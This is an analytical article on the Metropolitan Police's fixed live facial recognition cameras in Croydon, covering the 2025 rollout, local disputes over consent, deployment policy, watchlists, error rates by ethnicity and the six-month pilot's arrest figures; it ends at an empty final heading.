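# The Metropolitan Police's fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon

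## The plan for Croydon, the Met's reasons and the local response

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares people's faces, as they pass a camera, with a list of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran it for years from marked vans with cameras on the roof. On 1 October 2025 the force began using it in Croydon, a borough in the south of the city, with cameras attached to lampposts and other structures in the town centre. This was the first time the Met had used LFR in London without a van. The plan had been public since March, and people in Croydon had spent the six months before the cameras went live arguing over whether anyone there had agreed to them.

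A deployment is an authorised police operation, lasting some hours, during which the LFR cameras are on. For each deployment, officers assemble a watchlist of images of the people they are seeking. The software converts every passing face into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for each watchlist image and produces a similarity score (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). If the score is above a threshold set by the police, officers get an alert that the passer-by may be on the watchlist. They then decide whether to stop the person. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor of London. She wants the Met to stop using LFR, but her counts of deployments are based on the Met's own data.

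### From vans to lampposts

The Met first tried LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it operationally in February 2020. Garbett counts three deployments in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023 and 180 in 2024. Deployments in Croydon began near the start of this increase. On 7 December 2023, officers using LFR arrested seven men in the town centre for offences that included rape, robbery and fraud, the local news site Inside Croydon (2023) reported the next day. The Met said at the time that LFR was an "overt policing tactic" and not "a ubiquitous tool that uses lots of CCTV cameras" to track everyone in London.

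The vans came back almost weekly, but it is unclear how many arrests they led to. By Garbett's figures, the Met used LFR in Croydon more than 30 times between the start of 2024 and March 2025, scanning 128,518 faces and making 133 arrests. A review that went to a council committee in March 2025 put the arrests at over 200 since December 2023. In January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* gave a total of 249 since the start of 2024, but did not specify whether this included the 103 arrests from the pilot's first three months. If it did, the vans accounted for 146 arrests over 21 months, which is hard to reconcile with the council's figure of over 200 by March 2025. If it did not, the council's figure is plausible and Garbett's looks low or out of date.

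In March 2025 Superintendent Mitch Carr, who led neighbourhood policing for the Met in south London, wrote to community groups and local leaders to say he was working to install fixed LFR cameras in Croydon town centre. The OECD's *UK's First Permanent AI Facial Recognition Cameras in South London* (2025) dates the Times report of the plan to 23 March, and other outlets followed within a day or two. According to Inside Croydon's *Big Brother arrives in Croydon with Orwellian police cameras* (2025), the sites were North End (the main shopping street) and London Road. Inside Croydon expected the cameras to go live in June or July and to replace the visits from the vans.

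The cameras missed their planned summer start. In mid-July, *Campaigners say fixed facial recognition cameras are "dystopian"* (2025), by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, still described the installation as under way. The launch was quiet, and residents who subscribed to local crime messages learned from Neighbourhood Alert's *Static Live Facial Recognition Cameras in Croydon Town Centre* that the cameras had started on 1 October and that two deployments had already led to 17 arrests. The installation was also larger than first reported. In spring 2025, Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon* mentioned two cameras, but 15 were installed, according to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. The Met describes two locations, one at each end of the high street, which may explain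 the earlier figure.

### Why fixed cameras, and why Croydon

Carr gave mostly practical reasons in the message that Heren (2025) quoted at length in *Met Police gets first permanent facial recognition cameras in London*. The vans were in high demand across London, and the Met had four, with two more on order. Fixed cameras would give officers "much more flexibility around the days and times" of operations and make LFR "far more embedded as a 'business as usual' approach". Carr added that officers would switch the cameras on only when colleagues were on the ground to respond to alerts.

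In a January 2026 statement, the Met said it chose Croydon because the borough was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had been a success. The Met's published LFR policy of September 2024 defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for its own police district. Every district in London has such areas, so this doesn't explain why the Met chose Croydon over other boroughs. But the Met was already using LFR in Croydon more often than in most boroughs. By Garbett's count, Croydon had 55 deployments from 2020 to early 2026, more than any other borough except Westminster, which had 75. Because the Met was short of vans, it had an obvious reason to install fixed cameras in a place where it deployed so often.

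The Met has also presented LFR in Croydon as a response to local demand. In the BBC's *Street furniture to be used for facial recognition*, the force said the technology came from listening to concerns about "serious violence and other issues like theft and criminal damage". Inside Croydon was unconvinced. The borough had 11 killings in 2023, but on what the site called a typical day, the van on North End led to eight arrests. Most were of people who had missed court dates over theft or criminal damage, and none was for an obviously violent offence. One day is limited evidence, and the first deployment had found men wanted for rape and grievous bodily harm, but the figures suggest that violence featured more in the Met's case for LFR than in the resulting arrests.

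"Business as usual" became the most widely repeated phrase. Carr meant it as an operational convenience, while the Greens at City Hall called the decision "a dangerous step toward normalising invasive surveillance technology". Both were largely describing facial recognition becoming routine.

### "Permanent" and "first"

Most of the national press called the cameras permanent. Big Brother Watch's *The Met to install permanent live facial recognition cameras* (2025) rounds up that week's headlines and shows the word in The Times, ITV News, the Daily Mail, Metro, the Evening Standard and GB News. A Met spokesperson objected, telling Computer Weekly that the scheme was a temporary pilot and that the cameras were not fixed.

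The second claim is hard to reconcile with Carr, who had written of "fixed LFR cameras". The BBC's description was better. It called the cameras permanent fixtures on street furniture, installed as part of a pilot and switched on only when officers were using them. Of the two descriptions given in March 2025, "temporary pilot" has proved the less accurate. The six-month pilot ended in March 2026, according to Croydon BID's *Croydon Town Centre sees positive results from live facial recognition pilot*, and the Met went on using the cameras. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published that November, still used the word "permanently".

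The description of Croydon's cameras as the first in the UK, which most headlines used, also needs qualifying. Earlier in the same month, South Wales Police had run a network of LFR cameras across the centre of Cardiff for two Six Nations rugby matches. Big Brother Watch, which opposes both schemes, called the Cardiff network "a UK first" in *Facial recognition cameras in Croydon should alarm all Londoners* (2025). That network was temporary, so Croydon could still be called the first place where police left such cameras up. In September 2025, a month before the Croydon launch, Hammersmith and Fulham council in London announced that it was adding LFR to twenty of its own CCTV cameras at ten locations. Garbett, who reports this, does not say when they began to work.

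The Met claimed only that this was the first time in London that it had mounted LFR cameras on existing structures and run deployments without a van. That claim is narrower than the headlines and easier to defend. Inside Croydon was wrong to state later that police first trialled LFR in this country on North End in 2023, because the first trial took place seven years earlier. The Croydon arrangement was still unusual in April 2026, when two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described LFR cameras as "generally moveable rather than fixed" in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

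### Who agreed to it

Ria Patel is a Green councillor for Fairfield ward, which includes North End and part of London Road. In March 2025, Patel told Inside Croydon that there had been "no discussion of installing these cameras at Croydon Council", that residents had been given no say, and that the plans must stop. The Met replied in Computer Weekly that it always engages with councils, business leaders and local people but, like every police force, is operationally independent.

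The council's records mostly support Patel's account. In spring 2024, according to minutes from Croydon Council, the Scrutiny and Overview Committee, which examines policing in the borough, heard that police had arrested almost 100 people in the town centre since the start of the year because of more police activity and the introduction of facial recognition. Members also heard that independent auditors had checked the technology for disparities by ethnicity and gender. On 25 March 2025, two days after The Times's story, the committee's agenda included the annual review of the borough's community safety partnership. The review praised LFR and added that in 2025 "we will be seeking to evolve how this technology is used". Computer Weekly found no other reference to LFR in the committee's minutes for that year. The passage it quotes doesn't mention lampposts, so members would have been unlikely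 to learn of the plan from it.

Members of the public submitted questions about LFR for Croydon's elected executive mayor, the Conservative Jason Perry, to answer at the full council meeting of 16 April 2025. The council refused the questions, as reported in Inside Croydon's *10,000 sign Liberty petition against facial recognition cameras* (2025). By January 2026, Perry was saying in the Met's press release that the council had "worked closely" with the force to support the trial. So "the council never discussed it" and "we engage with councils" can both be true, because the mayor's administration cooperated with the Met but the elected councillors had no debate.

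A debate would not have bound the police in any case. Newham council voted in January 2023 for the Met to stop using LFR there, and Garbett counts 31 deployments in the borough since. Islington passed a similar motion in July 2024, with the support of the council's leader, Kaya Comer-Schwartz. Within months she was the nominee for deputy mayor for policing, and she agreed before the London Assembly that the mayor should not interfere in the Met's operational independence. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, likewise said in December 2025 that it is for the police to decide where to deploy LFR and that the mayor's role is to scrutinise.

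Whether the Met consulted local people about the cameras is disputed. Croydon councillors told Garbett that the force never held a consultation it had promised on installing them. The Met says it runs engagement sessions with residents and councillors, where officers explain how LFR works, how they use intelligence and what the safeguards are. As described, these sessions brief people about a decision already taken. The Croydon Safer Neighbourhood Board, the obvious standing forum for fuller consultation, had barely resumed its work after a long period of inactivity. The 2024 minutes record that it was meeting again after the pandemic, while a later notice among Inside Croydon's *Live Facial Recognition cameras* articles described a forthcoming session as one of its first public meetings in six years.

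The cameras also had some support in Croydon. In a newsletter in early 2026 Perry wrote that "our residents told us they support the use of this technology", but he did not say how they had told him. The Met cites 85 per cent support among Londoners. Croydon BID, which represents town-centre businesses, had been promoting LFR since the Met was deploying it from vans. Readers commenting on Inside Croydon's March 2025 article were divided. Some called the cameras great news and hoped they would keep persistent shoplifters away. Another complained that a survey linked by a supporter asked only whether people were for or against LFR, and told them nothing about how the technology works or fails. That is a fair criticism of most polling on LFR, and nobody seems to have asked Croydon residents a better question.

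### Scanning everyone to find a few

Campaigners' main objection was that LFR checks everybody who walks past, whether the cameras are on vans or lampposts. Liberty (2025), a human rights organisation, compared it to showing your ID at a checkpoint to go to the shops. Garbett said the police in Croydon had scanned 128,518 faces and made 133 arrests, or about 966 people scanned for each arrest, and that the rest had been tracked "for no reason at all". Big Brother Watch (2025) added that the Met's watchlists can include vulnerable people and victims of crime as well as suspects, and that Parliament had passed no law mentioning facial recognition.

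Chris Philp, the Conservative MP for Croydon South and shadow home secretary, gave the fullest reply, calling fixed cameras "the logical next step". He said the vans had caught around 200 wanted people in Croydon in a year, including at least two rapists who would otherwise have stayed free, and that opponents should explain why they did not want such people arrested. He also said there were "no legitimate privacy concerns", because the system automatically deletes the images of anyone not on the list.

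Deletion answers the worry that the police are building a record of who goes where. It doesn't answer Liberty's objection, which is to the check itself, just as a guard who hands your passport straight back has still checked it. The two sides disagree about whether a check that takes a fraction of a second and leaves no record is a harm, and arrest figures cannot settle that. The ratio of faces to arrests is a weaker argument than its prominence suggests, because it depends heavily on how busy the street is. Croydon's ratio was better than that of London as a whole, where there has been one arrest for roughly every 2,500 faces since 2020, according to Garbett's figures. When Computer Weekly asked the Met whether the disparity between scans and arrests was proportionate, the Met did not respond on that point.

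Patel made a related complaint that police had stopped and questioned hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. London-wide figures for 2024 in the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place in* (2025) give this some support, with 695 matches leading to no action, compared with 575 arrests. But a match that led to no action was not necessarily a mistake, because watchlists also include people living under court conditions, and an officer may stop one of them, find that they are complying and let them go.

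The critics wanted different things. In a petition with nearly 10,000 signatures by mid-April 2025, Liberty asked for legal limits: a judge's approval for each use, watchlists restricted to people reasonably suspected of serious crime, and no use against journalists, whistleblowers or protesters. Big Brother Watch wanted a halt until Parliament had legislated. Garbett wanted the Met to stop at once. Inside Croydon reported that Croydon's Labour politicians said nothing in March 2025. One of them, the Croydon West MP Sarah Jones, promised legislation in November 2026 as policing minister.

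### Where the Met points the cameras

Garbett also objected on racial grounds to where the Met used facial recognition. On 25 March 2025 she published figures showing that 92 of the Met's 180 deployments in 2024 took place in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than London as a whole. She argued that the choice of places "reinforces the troubling assumption" that some communities are more likely to be criminal. The assurance the scrutiny committee had received was about a separate matter, whether the software makes more errors with Black faces. Liam Shrivastava, a Labour councillor in Lewisham, said that putting the cameras in Croydon conflicted with the Met's own Race Action Plan, and that moving them from vans to street furniture turned overt surveillance into covert surveillance.

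Ninety-two out of 180 is 51 per cent. Judging whether that is disproportionate requires the share of all London areas, or better, of all its crime hotspots, that are above the average, and Garbett gave neither. The locations were also approximate, because the Met had not given her precise ones. Her 2026 count is stronger evidence. In 2025 the Met carried out 145 deployments in wards with a smaller White share of residents than the London average, and 86 in other wards. The two results cannot show a trend, because she switched from measuring the share of Black residents to measuring the share of White residents.

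Computer Weekly reported that Black people make up 40.1 per cent of Croydon's population, compared with 13.5 per cent of London's. The Croydon figure appears to come from Garbett's release, which gives it for Thornton Heath, a single district of the borough. It therefore does not describe Croydon as a whole or the town centre, where the fixed cameras are. Computer Weekly made the same mistake with Haringey and Lewisham, giving figures that are for Northumberland Park and Deptford High Street.

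The Met says it chooses sites according to crime, with an intelligence-led assessment of threat, harm and risk before each deployment. Even if the Met is sincere, this approach could still leave Black Londoners walking past more cameras than others do. Garbett also wondered whether LFR arrests might push up an area's crime rate and so justify more LFR. Officers told her that they do not, because the rate counts crimes committed in an area, not arrests made there. In February 2026 she was still waiting for the mayor to confirm this in writing. Under the 2024 policy, however, a place can be a hotspot on the basis of crime data, police intelligence or officers' "operational experience" of where crime is likely to happen next.

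## How the fixed cameras work, from choosing the site to an arrest

On Thursday 16 April 2026 the Met ran LFR on North End for two hours and 27 minutes. About 12,510 faces passed the cameras, the software produced 18 alerts and officers made nine arrests. These figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the year's deployments across London up to mid-October. The log doesn't show whether the cameras were on lampposts or vans, but the Met had kept using the fixed cameras after the pilot ended in March. The day was fairly typical of the 30 North End deployments in the log, which averaged 14 alerts and eight arrests.

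Officers follow the same steps each time. Most of the rules are in the 2024 policy, which Holgate and Farbey quoted at length when they ruled on a legal challenge to it. The Met expected to publish updated documents by March 2026, but in November a notice on its website still listed the existing ones as in force.

### Choosing and approving the site

The policy allows LFR for three purposes: policing a hotspot, protecting an event or critical infrastructure, and finding a particular person believed from intelligence to be nearby. Every North End deployment in the log was for a crime hotspot.

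To find hotspots, the Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over the map of London. Each hexagon has 200-metre sides and covers about ten hectares. Analysts give each one three scores: the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did (using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights offences by seriousness), and the number of days on which crimes happened. The last score distinguishes a place with persistent crime from one where many crimes happened on a single day. Because the grid doesn't follow the street plan, analysts also adjust each hexagon's score to account for its neighbours' scores. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, told the High Court that moving a hexagon 12 metres would therefore be unlikely to matter.

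Officers can put cameras in a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of one. How much this restricts them is disputed. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London who gave evidence for the policy's challengers, estimated that 47 per cent of the Met's area could count as a hotspot, or 85 per cent with access routes included. Chiswick estimated that hotspots made up 25 per cent of London, and that the parts of them where cameras could physically go made up 7.6 per cent. Utley then counted only roads and paths and got 62 per cent.

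Some of the gap may come from the policy's wording. A place can qualify on either its crime rate or its rise in crime, so the top quarters on the two measures can together cover nearly half the map. The final figures also measure different things, since Chiswick's is a share of all London, including back gardens and the Thames, while Utley's is a share of the streets. The share of streets is more useful for people wondering how often they might walk through an eligible area.

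Each deployment at a qualifying site still needs approval. An officer applies on a standard form, names the main types of crime at the hotspot, and supplies assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. A more senior authorising officer then decides whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits fairly balance the interference with people's rights. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work.

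The policy's guidance on that balance is that people can expect less privacy on a busy central London street than in a quiet suburban park, and more near clinics, schools and places of worship. The authorising officer must also consider how many cameras there are and how much they cover, which matters more for Croydon's fixed cameras than it did for a van.

### Who is on the watchlist

Officers build the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the cameras go on. At a crime hotspot it may include:

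- people whom the local police district suspects of the types of crime named on the form;
- people whom the Met suspects of serious crime;
- people wanted by the courts;
- people under court orders connected with the named types of crime, if breaking the order could lead to arrest;
- offenders whom the police and other agencies supervise jointly to protect the public, such as registered sex offenders.

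The types of crime covered range from terrorism to theft and damage to property. Victims and vulnerable people can be on a watchlist, as Big Brother Watch complains, but officers may add them only when specific intelligence suggests they are likely to be near the cameras.

Across 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 entries, according to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The watchlist for 16 April 2026 had 17,808 entries, and by October the lists for North End had more than 18,400.

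Most of the list seems to be the same wherever the cameras are, although the Metropolitan Police describes each list as "bespoke" and "intelligence-led". According to the log, the list for North End had 18,173 entries on 13 August 2026, and the list for King's Cross, on the other side of the Thames, had 18,174. On 15 October the lists for North End and Marble Arch differed in length by two entries. Similar sizes don't prove that the names were the same, but lists drawn up separately for each place would be unlikely to be so close in size. The rules also make a large overlap likely, because people wanted by the courts or suspected of serious crime can go on a list anywhere in London. Computer Weekly reported that senior officers told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they select images by the crime category attached to the photo, without assessing the threat each person poses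 in the particular context.

### From a passing face to a police stop

The 15 cameras are divided between the two ends of North End, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). Each camera can capture faces reliably in only part of its field of view, called the "Zone of Recognition" in the policy. The street is pedestrianised, according to the engineering body IET, so people can walk anywhere across its width, and one camera at each end would probably miss many of them. Anyone who walks the whole street passes both sites and may be counted twice, so the log's totals are best read as numbers of faces rather than of different people.

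Staff monitor the video remotely, and the Met told Computer Weekly that the system is exactly the same as the one in its vans. The Met began full operations in 2020 with NEC-3, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist. On 16 April, it made more than 220 million comparisons in under two and a half hours. The operator sees the video with all faces blurred except those that have triggered an alert.

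After an alert, specially trained officers on the street compare the two images. They have to allow for anything that might have caused a software error, such as poor light. Under the policy, they are generally expected to then speak to the person, although a stop must never follow automatically. An alert alone is not enough to arrest, search or detain anyone, so officers should make further checks first. On 16 April the Met classed all 18 alerts as correct. Nine led to arrests, one had another outcome and eight led to no action.

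The checks can be unpleasant for someone the software has misidentified. In February 2024, under the Met's previous policy, an alert near London Bridge station led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker. The man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother. Officers doubted they had the right man but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A passport photo on his phone eventually confirmed his identity. Comparing the images had not prevented the stop, and officers are likely to find errors caused by family resemblance the hardest to spot.

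If a face produces no alert, the system deletes its biometric template at once. Officers must delete the watchlist as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours at most. The policy allows up to 31 days for deleting the video. Chris Philp's assurance that the system automatically deletes the images of anyone not on the list is therefore too broad, since it holds for the templates but not necessarily for the video.

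### What changes without a van

With the older system, officers had to be in the van while the cameras ran. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* presents remote monitoring as the main benefit because it frees the vans for use elsewhere. Officers still have to be on the street whenever the cameras are on, so the fixed system reduces the need for vehicles more than the need for officers.

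Fixed cameras also seem to make short operations practical. The 18 North End deployments from mid-April to mid-October averaged under three and a half hours, and none lasted five hours. Elsewhere in London, deployments commonly lasted five or six hours. The Met also says the average time to locate a wanted person fell by more than half compared with van deployments, but it hasn't explained how it measured this.

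The van was also meant to be noticed. The BBC published a photograph of Croydon in February 2024 that shows a white van with cameras on its roof and a red warning sign tied to a lamppost. Fixed cameras need no van, so passers-by depend mainly on the sign to know the cameras are there. Liam Shrivastava, the Lewisham councillor, based his charge of covert surveillance on this.

Under its policy, the Met should announce deployments in advance on its website and through channels such as social media, except in urgent cases and some that depend on sensitive intelligence. During a deployment, it must have officers available to answer questions, marked vehicles or hoardings, and signs or an equivalent, such as loudspeaker announcements. The signs must be outside the Zone of Recognition, so that people can read them before a camera scans their faces. They are temporary, like those photographed at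 a London deployment in May 2026 for Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The Met can meet these requirements without a van, and a leaflet it released in 2023 already listed lampposts and street signs as places for cameras.

In law, surveillance is covert when the police carry it out in a way meant to keep people unaware of it. Cameras that the police announce and signpost don't fit that description, and Holgate and Farbey accepted that LFR under the policy is overt. But the College of Policing's national guidance for forces, *Live facial recognition*, warns that a deployment may amount to covert surveillance even when the camera system is overt.

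Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the court case with Thompson and has watched many of the Met's deployments. She told the judges that the Met's signs were inadequate and that its announcements on social media didn't make clear where the cameras would be. The judges did not rule on these complaints, because the case was about the policy, not how officers carry it out.

Shrivastava was wrong about the law, but fixed cameras make the scanning harder to notice than vans did. A van was hard to miss, and anyone could see that the scanning was over once it drove off. A camera on a lamppost looks much the same on or off, so people on North End depend on the signs to know whether the police are checking their faces.

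### How often the software is wrong

True matches tend to score higher than strangers, but the two ranges overlap, because light, angle and age change how a person looks in each image and some strangers look alike. A higher threshold stops more strangers from triggering alerts, but it also lets more wanted people walk past undetected, for example if they are looking down or the police have only an old photo of them.

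The Met kept the threshold at 0.6 from 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for two weeks in July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The log records the remaining false alerts, but it can't show how many people on the watchlist passed without an alert, because nobody knows they were there.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, carried out the main independent test of the software for the Met in 2023, using footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, it found one false match for every 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one for every 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000. The rate was ten times higher with the longer list because the software compared each passer-by with ten times as many people.

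The Met reported one false alert from the 470,000 faces it counted during the Croydon pilot. At the rate for a list of 10,000 people, that many faces would have produced about 78 false alerts. With a list of 17,000, about the size the Met was using in Croydon in early 2026, there would have been over 130.

The higher threshold explains part of this difference. Between January and early September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces across London. The 2026 log contains 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.6 million faces, or about one in 270,000. But even the 2024 rate was several times lower than the laboratory's, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

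The Met may undercount its errors, but the street results are better than the test predicts on any reading of its log. The log has a separate column for "true alerts unconfirmed", with about 50 entries for the year, presumably cases in which officers thought the match was right but never established who the person was. If all of those matches were wrong, the error rate would still be about one in 70,000.

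For the people whom officers stop, the share of alerts that are false matters more than the rate of false alerts per face. In London that share was 2.1 per cent from January to early September 2024, and none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. On North End, one of the 421 alerts logged between January and mid-October 2026 was confirmed as false.

### Accuracy by ethnicity and gender

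Chiswick told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, either in how often the software recognised people on the list or in how often it wrongly matched others. The policy's challengers did not dispute this. The result applies to a threshold of 0.6 and to lists much shorter than those the Met now uses.

The errors on the street look less evenly spread across ethnic groups. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the software wrongly picked out ten people among more than three million faces, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the force's annual report. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. Eight of the ten were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.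 Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Eight out of ten is a lopsided result, even in so small a sample. If Black people had made up 13.5 per cent of those scanned, their share of London's population, and everyone had run the same risk of a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is less than one in 100,000. Given where the Met deploys LFR, the true share was probably higher, but even at 40 per cent the chance would be only about one in 80. The result would be unsurprising only if roughly half of those at risk of a false alert were Black. The Met may have had grounds for such a comparison, but a small sample alone doesn't justify its conclusion.

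This may be consistent with the laboratory results, because false alerts depend on who is on the watchlist as well as on the software. If Black people make up a larger share of the watchlist than of passers-by, each Black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. Software that is equally accurate for every pair of faces would then still wrongly flag Black people more often. A fairer algorithm would not correct this disparity, but a shorter watchlist would reduce the number of people affected.

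## What the six-month pilot found

In January 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported 13 deployments and 103 arrests in the pilot's first three months, and said the pilot had helped cut crime in Fairfield ward by 12 per cent. In May the force gave totals for the full six months, October 2025 to March 2026: 24 deployments, 173 arrests, over 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was 21 per cent lower.

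Subtracting the January totals from the May totals leaves 11 deployments and 70 arrests, but the Metropolitan Police log lists 12 deployments on North End between January and March, with 89 arrests. The most likely explanation is that the "first three months" included part of January. The log lists exactly 70 arrests from 22 January onwards, so the first 103 arrests probably include those made on 9 and 16 January. That would also explain why Inside Croydon reported a false alert for October to December, when the log has one on 9 January. The deployment counts would still differ by one.

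The Met reported one arrest for every 35 minutes of operation, so 173 arrests imply about 101 hours of operation. The cameras were therefore on for about 2.3 per cent of the 4,368 hours in six months.

The 35 minutes per arrest measures how long the cameras ran, not how many hours officers worked. Garbett asked how many officers attend deployments and for how long, but the Met does not record the hours and could not give exact officer numbers. If ten officers were on the street, each arrest took nearly six officer-hours, excluding paperwork. Without the real number, nobody outside the Met can tell whether the same officers would have caught more wanted people some other way.

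### What the arrests were for

Of the 173 arrests, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. The Met said in January that a third of the arrests up to then were for violence against women and girls, including strangulation and sexual assault, and that others were for burglary, possession of offensive weapons and recall to prison. In May it said that some of those arrested were wanted for kidnap and rape.

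The Metropolitan Police has not published a full breakdown of the offences. The log records the outcome of each alert but not the offence, although the force told a freedom of information applicant in 2025 that it was looking to publish this. Across London, theft and related offences were the most common reason for an LFR arrest, followed by breaches of orders and bail, according to Garbett's summary of the Met's annual report. Croydon may well have been similar.

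The cases varied widely. Officers arrested a 41-year-old man wanted for a rape in Croydon in November, and a 25-year-old who had broken the conditions of an electronic tag after an alleged strangulation and later received 18 months in prison. They also arrested a 55-year-old man who had failed to report to Croydon police station as a court order required. He received four months. The Met's first example in both releases was a 36-year-old woman who had been at large for over 20 years after missing a court date for an assault in 2004. Garbett pointed out that she was probably 15 at the time.

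The Met also said that 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests were committed in Croydon, which it took as a sign that the pilot could keep hotspots safe. The other 39 per cent were committed elsewhere, as one would expect when most of the watchlist seems to be the same across London. Arresting someone on North End for a burglary in another borough is useful, but it gives less reason to expect crime on North End to fall than an arrest for a local offence does.

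### Comparing the cameras with the vans

The pilot produced one arrest for about every 2,700 faces. The van-era figures come from Garbett, as reported by Computer Weekly, and the figures for early 2026 are totals from the Met's log.

| Deployments | Faces | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon vans, start of 2024 to March 2025 (Computer Weekly) | over 128,000 | 133 | over 960 |
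| All London, mostly 2024 (Computer Weekly) | nearly 2 million | 804 | about 2,500 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 (Metropolitan Police) | 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| North End, January to March 2026 (Metropolitan Police) | 262,126 | 89 | about 2,900 |
| Rest of London, January to March 2026 (Metropolitan Police) | 1.02 million | 269 | about 3,800 |

On these figures, the fixed cameras scanned almost three times as many faces for each arrest as the vans had in Croydon. But the van total covers the whole borough, and it averages fewer than 4,300 faces per deployment, compared with about 19,600 in the pilot. Some of that difference is probably due to people being counted twice, once at each end of North End. During two years of van visits, police may also have caught some of the wanted people who used the town centre, and others may have learned to stay away. The figure of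 133 arrests is also in doubt, because the council's review reported over 200.

Per deployment, the fixed cameras did better. They averaged seven arrests, while the vans averaged four at most.

Computer Weekly reported the 804 London arrests as the total for 2024, but Garbett's release that month gave 575 for the year, and the Met said only that it had made "over 500". The 804 figure probably covers every deployment since 2020.

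A comparison within the same three months avoids most of these difficulties. Between January and March 2026 officers made an arrest every 34 minutes on North End and every 71 minutes at the Met's other sites, so the interval on North End was just over 50 per cent shorter. The Met may have made a similar comparison when it claimed in January that the average time to locate wanted people had fallen by "more than 50%" compared with vans, though it must have used earlier data. If so, its figure reflects how often officers made an arrest while the cameras were on, not how long the police had been looking for anyone.

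Much of the difference seems to come from the number of passers-by. The North End cameras counted about 5,200 faces an hour, roughly 60 per cent more than the 3,200 counted elsewhere. Each face was also about 30 per cent more likely to lead to an arrest. Neither number shows that cameras on lampposts find people faster than a van would in the same place. Inside Croydon described a "typical" van day on North End that ended with eight arrests, slightly above the pilot's average. To compare the two systems fairly, the Met would have to run both there on comparable days and report how many hours each ran.

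### What one false alert can show

Officers spoke briefly to the person wrongly picked out during the pilot and let them go. Inside Croydon wrote that one of the 103 arrests resulted from a false alert, but the Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

One false alert in 470,000 faces is a good result, but a single event is too little to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If false alerts happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent range for that rate runs from about one in 19 million to one in 84,000, a more than 200-fold difference. At the higher rate, the pilot would have produced five or six false alerts on average, and the chance of one or none would have been about 2.5 per cent. There would have been the same chance of seeing any false alerts at the lower rate.

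In July 2026 the London Assembly passed a motion supporting LFR that cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in London in 2025, or about one in 250,000. At that rate, the Croydon pilot would have had about two false alerts on average, with a 44 per cent chance of one or none. So there is no sign that the fixed cameras are more or less accurate than the vans, which is unsurprising because both use the same software.

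The log for North End records another 359,000 faces between April and mid-October 2026, with no confirmed false alerts. Together with the pilot, that makes one false alert in about 829,000 faces, so the true rate is unlikely to be worse than about one in 149,000.

### From an alert to a charge

Even when the software is right, police often take no action after an alert. From January to March the North End cameras produced 161 alerts, of which 89 led to an arrest and 57 to no action. The arrest rate was 55 per cent, compared with about 46 per cent across London in the year to September 2025. For that year, Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives 2,077 alerts, and the Met gives 962 arrests. By Garbett's count, officers in London stopped 925 people in 2025 without taking further action and arrested 1,130. She argues that a stop embarrasses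 innocent people and takes up their time, and the police need not give them any record of it to show an employer.

By January 2026, 193 of the 249 LFR arrests that the Met had counted in Croydon since the start of 2024 had led to a charge or caution. Inside Croydon calculated this as a 77.5 per cent "success" rate and concluded that in almost a quarter of cases "the cameras have not identified a criminal".

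The software is right if the person in the street is the person on the watchlist, whether or not that person is later charged. A charge depends on the evidence, on whether witnesses cooperate and on what the police wanted the person for. Someone recalled to prison goes back to serve an existing sentence, and a court can deal with a person who missed a hearing under the original case, so neither necessarily needs a new charge. Some of the 56 may also still have been under investigation when the Met did its count. The Met doesn't say how many fall into each group, but nothing suggests that officers arrested 56 wrong people.

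The Met described the people arrested in the pilot as "wanted criminals", although many were suspects whom no court had convicted of the offence in question. A charge or caution is not a conviction, and the total of 193 charges and cautions includes some from arrests made in the years when the Met used vans. The Met has published no charge figure for the pilot's 173 arrests. The closest comparison is London as a whole, where the Met says over 1,000 of about 1,400 people arrested through LFR had been charged or cautioned by October 2025.

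### Did the cameras reduce crime?

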